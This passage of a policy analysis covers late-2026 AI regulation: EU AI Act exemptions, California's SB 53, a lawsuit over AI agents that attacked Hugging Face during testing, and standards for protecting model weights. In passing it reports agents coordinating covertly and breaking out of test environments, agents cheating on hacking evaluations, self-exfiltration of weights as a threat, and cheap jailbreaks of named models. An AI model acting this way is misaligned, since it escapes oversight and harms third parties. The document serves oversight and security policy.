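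The first major use of these powers may concern models in testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by AI agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such tests because of an exemption for research.

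Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A hacking test of an unreleased model seems to fit that description. But under the same article, as adopted in 2024, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in those conditions.

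A developer's lawyer could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a kind of planned trial outside the laboratory, whereas these companies meant to keep their agents inside. That reading would exempt a developer that reached real systems through a configuration mistake, but not one that carefully planned a trial on the same systems. A court would have good reason to avoid this result because it would reward the mistake.

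The answer may also differ from model to model. The exemption covers only what happens before a model is sold or put into service, so the case for applying it is weak when customers or staff already use the model every day. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this second exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development.

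If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission can't use the AI Act against a developer whose test of such a model harmed a third party. Ordinary laws on hacking and damage would still apply to the developer, but they apply after the harm and don't require anyone to check the test environment first.

### What a duty to follow one's own framework achieves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its own safety policy, whereas before the company mostly risked embarrassment. The company may not make materially misleading statements about following its framework. It must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders who suspect it has quietly weakened a promise have a dated explanation to examine.

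Companies still write their own promises. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away safety and liability provisions. The remaining requirements have proved easy to copy, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks.

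The best defence of this approach comes from Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. (One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, an adviser works at OpenAI, and another writer works at the California office that receives the incident reports.)

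So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they report. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the summaries on internal use, but the law gives it no inspectors and no right to demand the underlying test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's own expert report had warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

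Checking a quarterly summary would not be technically hard. An examiner could ask for a list of every model that staff and agents used that quarter, with dates and computing time, and compare it with the summary. The developer would need to explain any heavily used model missing from the summary. The examiner could then choose one promised protection and try to defeat it.

Outside auditors could do this work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares them to accounting firms, which examine a company's books for people who can't. California legislators backed a bill that would let independent verification bodies examine AI safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. But a voluntary scheme would probably attract the most careful developers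 before the ones the state most needs to check.

New York could go further without passing another law. RAISE lets the responsible office write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so that office could ask for the evaluation data behind each summary. California's version does not grant this general power.

Employees are the other source of evidence. SB 53 protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The title slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else who reports a violation. Employees outside the safety team are less protected when a danger breaks no rule. An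 engineer who reports that a lawful training run is going badly wrong, for example, has much less protection than a colleague on the safety team. RAISE has no whistleblower provisions.

### What California still has to decide

Singer and colleagues identify several choices that will shape how SB 53 works, starting with which companies it covers. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The 10^26 threshold is easy to apply, but it misses capable models trained efficiently. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) found that the threshold excluded DeepSeek's models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

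The compute limit also gets weaker with time. If training keeps getting more efficient at the pace seen up to 2023, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train one year will take about 3.5 × 10^25 the next, so a developer could match its capabilities without being covered by the law. Lowering the limit every year would fix this but would also bring smaller companies under the law. A test based on capability would track the danger more closely, but the developer would have to run it before anyone knew whether the law applied.

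California also has to decide how much detail a framework needs. The state could accept a sentence about "industry-standard access controls" or require something an examiner could test. It is also unclear how officials should sort incident reports so that trivial ones don't delay urgent ones. In the longer run, Singer and colleagues want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. That automation would happen inside a company, possibly months before a release.

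Congress could make some of these decisions irrelevant. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from September that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### A lawsuit in place of a rule

SB 53 does not specify how a developer should isolate an agent during a test. On 16 November 2026, California still sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. SB 53 does not prevent such suits, because its duties add to those under other laws.

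A foreseeability argument depends on what a careful developer would have known and done in July. METR's investigation contains evidence for both sides. Its account of the agents' message board suggests poor supervision, but an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was new. The US government published its ten practices only in October, so OpenAI can fairly object to being judged by guidance that did not exist in July. California can answer that checking whether a test network is really closed was not a new idea.

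A judgment in California's favor would matter to every developer, because a general duty of reasonable care would then apply to training and testing even if no legislature had defined "deployment". But a case can take years, and a settlement might leave no ruling on what adequate isolation requires. Courts also depend on someone discovering the harm, which is hardest when a model has never left the company.

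### Secrecy, cost and slower research

Developers have serious reasons to resist stricter duties on training and internal use. An internal model may be the most valuable thing a company owns, and a report on how staff use it could help a competitor or a spy. Both states keep these reports out of public records, but the reports can still leak, and a state office probably has a smaller security budget than a frontier developer.

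Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals can already see secret material under confidentiality rules. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. States would not have to build their own, but each additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak. It would be safer for examiners to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the company.

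Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If compliance took 20 people at $1 million each, it would cost the fictional company 0.1% of its revenue. The same team would cost a developer just over the $500 million revenue limit about 4%, which is a burden and a reason to scale the duties with company size.

The strongest objection to duties on internal use is that they could slow research, including safety research. Developers make many versions of a model, and most are never used for anything important. If each of 50 versions needed a one-week assessment before use, the assessments would take almost a year of work. AEI prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

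Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Most of the 50 versions would then need no assessment. But the company would describe what each model does, and regulators couldn't easily check. A threshold for the total computing power used to run a model internally would be easier to verify, though it could catch a harmless model that translates documents all day and miss a dangerous one that needs only an hour to do harm.

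A legislature could require an immediate assessment of any model with permission to change the company's code, launch training runs or reach the open internet, and an assessment of any other model after a set amount of use. An examiner could check both conditions from permission records and computing logs, which a well-run developer already keeps for its own security.

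## Writing the missing standards

An examiner reviewing permission records needs a written requirement to compare them with, and many of those requirements don't exist yet for frontier models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but no finished national or international standard deals specifically with copying a frontier model's weights.

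### From company practice to legal duty

A practice usually becomes a standard in four steps. First, one company adopts it. Then a government agency or industry group recommends it in guidance to others. A standards body such as ISO may turn that guidance into a consensus standard, which experts from many countries negotiate and national members vote on. Finally, a legislature, regulator or customer refers to the standard in a law or contract, so that ignoring it has consequences.

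These steps take very different amounts of time. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) during a step that lasts m months.

| Step | Example | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | OpenAI's training guidelines, after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | 2.5 months | 1.6 times |
| Shared guidance, fast | US practices on control incidents, after the same attack | 3 months | 1.8 times |
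| Shared guidance, slow | NIST's draft AI 800-1 on misuse | Over 28 months, unfinished | Over 200 times |
| Consensus standard | ISO's usual time from proposal to publication | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Reference in law | Colorado's 2024 AI law, which cited NIST's 2023 framework | 16 months | 22 times |

The last column contains calculated figures, not forecasts. METR measured slower growth in earlier years, so the actual increase since draft AI 800-1 appeared is smaller than the column shows.

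Slow standard-setting harms some requirements more than others. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights will make as much sense in 2029 as it does now, while a list of hacking tests could be useless within a year. Standards bodies can therefore use the slow process for stable rules and leave tests and numerical limits to guidance that an agency can revise quickly.

Company safety frameworks did not go through the consensus step. The UK government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). SB 53 made publication compulsory for large developers just over two years later. That is fast compared with ISO's usual pace, but legislators had no agreed text to cite.

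### Work under way in December 2026

Much of the American work comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is on the October incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA and on NIST's November draft about uplift. Older documents keep the old name, so a full search for the centre's work needs both.

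In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Such an order would make testing standards harder to write, because outsiders couldn't see which methods had worked. Publication did not stop entirely. In July, AISI released an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had carried out jointly with the centre.

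NIST's control overlays are the most relevant project for weights. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, again replacing "AI" with "SI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using generative assistants
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

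NIST lists weights, training data and test data among the components to protect. It aims to preserve their confidentiality, integrity and availability, which for weights means preventing anyone from stealing them, tampering with them or making them unusable.

Frontier developers most need the overlay for AI developers, but NIST started with the one for predictive AI, such as a program that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is a January annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, and it was still the latest one on the project's page in October. For developers, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a mapping from the security catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure software development and to draft AI 800-1, with the note "resources pending". The developer overlay would therefore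 rest partly on a draft that NIST hasn't finished.

NIST released a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the overlays are meant to complement this profile. An organisation could use the profile to decide which security outcomes matter most, and an overlay to find controls that achieve them.

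*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops and a literature review to categorize the kinds of monitoring done after release and the obstacles to each. It quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The report explains well why a monitoring standard is needed, but it doesn't supply one.

In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. This should make certificates more consistent, though companies will still choose their own controls. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, offers guidance on security threats to AI systems of every kind.

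European standards carry more legal weight because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's official journal. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025.

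The Commission's request covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not frontier model developers' duties. Article 55 of the AI Act lets these developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists.

| Work | Weights | Training | Frontier evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Named for protection | Training data named, developer overlay planned | No | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 |
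| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Only under general security | Only under general security | No | Draft, December 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-4 | No | No | No, only monitoring after release | Published, March 2026 |
| NIST drafts on benchmarks and uplift | No | No | Partly | Drafts, January and November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Only under general security | Only under general security | No | Draft in 2025 |
| European AI Act standards | Only within high-risk systems | Only for high-risk systems | No | First draft out for comment, October 2025 |

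None of these gives a frontier developer a finished control on weights or training that an assessor could test. But the SL5 Task Force's draft shows that a small group outside government can write an overlay for model weights.

### The UK institute's list of urgent practices

On 12 October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices that it thinks frontier developers need most urgently. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the publication as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. NIST's overlays and the European standards offer little guidance for those stages.

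AISI plans to develop the practices with industry instead of imposing them. This approach suits subjects that nobody yet understands well enough to regulate, but it also lets companies decline to take part.

AISI has evidence that most standards committees lack, because it tests the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Some of its other findings from 2026 would be easy to turn into requirements. It found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a standard could require testers to check successful attempts for cheating before reporting a score. It also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the agent's measured ability, so a standard could require testers to report the limit they used and the result at double that limit.

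### Catalogue, profile or hazard scale

Standards writers could extend a catalogue of cybersecurity controls, write a profile of a general AI framework, or have the government grade models by how dangerous they are.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compare three ways to arrange material borrowed from cybersecurity. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Each arrangement would treat the copying of weights differently:

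| Arrangement | Possible entry | What the writers could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| By function | Control who can copy weights, at every stage | Which entries matter most, and whether they cover every threat |
| By lifecycle stage | Protect checkpoints during training | Work that spans all stages, such as vetting staff |
| By threat | Stop a thief who has an administrator's password | Harm that involves no attacker |

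The last weakness matters more now than it did in 2023, because a committee working from a list of criminal methods might leave out an agent that copies its own weights. A detailed list of attack methods can also help attackers, so Ee and colleagues want the list's owners to consider limiting public access. That would conflict with the need for any company to be able to read the standard.

Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach, because NIST's AI framework already provides a structure for it, and developing the other two approaches alongside it. They also wanted NIST or an industry body to write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI. SP 800-53 lists about 1,000 controls for cybersecurity, and AI had no equivalent in 2023. More than three years later, NIST is still only planning its overlay for developers.

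A profile is easier to adopt, since a company that uses the NIST framework can add guidance under headings its staff know. But the writer of a profile has to use those headings. The Berkeley profile's advice on weights is under MEASURE 2.7, for example, so a company could follow NIST's original sentence there, ignore the additions and still truthfully say it uses the NIST framework.

Companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes replacing their judgment with a government hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards that each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents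 and publish them within six months.

The proposal borrows from the categories for American nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels for laboratories. The comparison is only partly convincing, because officials can categorize a nuclear facility by how much of each radioactive material it holds but have no such quantity for a model's abilities. Six months also looks optimistic next to the 28 months that NIST has spent on AI 800-1, although NIST and its partners took only three months to respond to the attack on Hugging Face.

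An overlay can describe how to approve a copy of the weights, but somebody still has to decide which models need that protection. Even a rough scale would help them decide, which a catalogue can't do. The best arrangement is probably a short government scale that assigns models to levels, with an overlay that specifies the controls for each level. A profile could then direct companies that already use the NIST framework to both.

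### A requirement for copying weights

The following draft shows what a testable entry in such an overlay might look like. It extends the two-person rule that NIST mentions in draft AI 800-1, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every file from which somebody could run the model or rebuild its weights, including checkpoints, backups and compressed versions |
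| Control | The storage system refuses to copy such a file until two people have signed the request with physical security keys. Neither may be the requester or work for the requester. The request names the file, destination, purpose and deletion date, and expires after 24 hours |
| Evidence | A log of every attempted copy, which neither the approvers nor the storage administrators can edit, and a monthly scan for copies on the company's and its suppliers' machines |
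| Test | With an administrator's account, the assessor tries 20 times to copy a decoy file that has the same protection as the weights, each time without a valid approval. The assessor then picks 30 real copies from a new scan and looks for their approvals |
| Result | The company passes only if every attempt fails and appears in the log within five minutes, and if every real copy has a matching approval |

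The assessor should vary the 20 attempts. One could use an expired approval, and another could change the destination after both people have signed. Others could go through the backup software or an AI agent's account. The storage system checks the signatures itself, so an intruder who takes over the web page where staff approve requests still can't forge a signature.

A rule that two people must approve each copy needs an exception for automatic copying. If a developer backs up a checkpoint every two hours during a 90-day training run, it makes 1,080 copies, and nobody will read 1,080 requests carefully. The two approvers could instead authorise a fixed route from one machine to another for a month at a time. To test this control, the assessor would try to redirect the copies.

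### Passing on paper

Suppose a company shows the assessor a well-written policy and records of 400 copy requests from the last quarter. Every request has two signatures, and the assessor finds nothing wrong in the documents.

But the cloud provider backs up the whole disk every night, and nobody at the company thought of this as copying. An administrator can also switch off the signature check during maintenance. The draft test would expose both problems, because the scan would find unapproved backups and an attempted copy through the administrator's account would succeed.

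It would not expose the approvers, who sign most requests within four seconds. To catch them, the assessor could slip in false requests with an obviously wrong destination. If the approvers let through one bad request in ten, the chance that they let through at least one of n false requests is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten requests and 96% for 30. The company's security chief would have to know about the exercise and block any copy that the approvers allowed.

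Whole frameworks can also satisfy the rules only on paper. METR (2025) released a fill-in template for a company safety framework, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could complete it and have a respectable document without changing its systems.

### Would early standards freeze poor practice?

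A standard written in 2023 would probably not have covered agents that attack other companies from inside a test environment. Companies might still have been following it in 2026 because auditors were checking for compliance. Weaknesses in the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework can also carry over into company rules that draw on them, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

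Lack of understanding is a good reason not to standardise some things yet, such as how strong safeguards against misuse must be. But two-person approval is an old idea that works in other industries, and waiting for better science would leave model weights less protected in the meantime.

Companies with weak safeguards can gain a lot from a standard that only requires existing defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports tests of the safeguards on four frontier models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. FAR.AI then published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. Such a standard gives the slowest companies a starting point, but it can't correct a weakness that every company shares, so it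 isn't a suitable target for the best ones.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for adopting consensus safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. This plan works only if someone is required to strengthen them. A standard could set an expiry date, perhaps two years after publication, so that it would lapse if nobody acted. It could also accept a different control that passes the same test, so that a company could replace approval by two people with something better.

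### Should large developers write the rules?

Large developers know how their systems work, and a committee without them could easily demand something impossible. They are also already drafting standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) considers which safeguards are sufficient against AI-assisted hacking. In November, the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale accounts for what the user gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use.

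A shared scale like this would be useful, but the Forum's members have an interest in low ratings for flaws in their own models. They could also favour controls they already have, or ones that smaller rivals can't afford.

The US government may give developers a larger role in writing standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A coalition including ARI (2026) and Consumer Reports instead asked the Senate in a letter for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government.

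The coalition's case is strongest for the pass mark. Developers can explain how a storage system works and propose ways to control it without deciding how many failed tests are acceptable. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, is a precedent. It writes detailed rules, but a government regulator generally has to approve them. Without a similar check, a self-regulatory body for AI would let the companies under the most commercial pressure decide what counts as safe.

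Government control doesn't guarantee an open process, however. In August, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework was still secret on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to answer them. It makes much less sense to keep the requirements secret, because outside experts can't point out a weak control if they can't read it.
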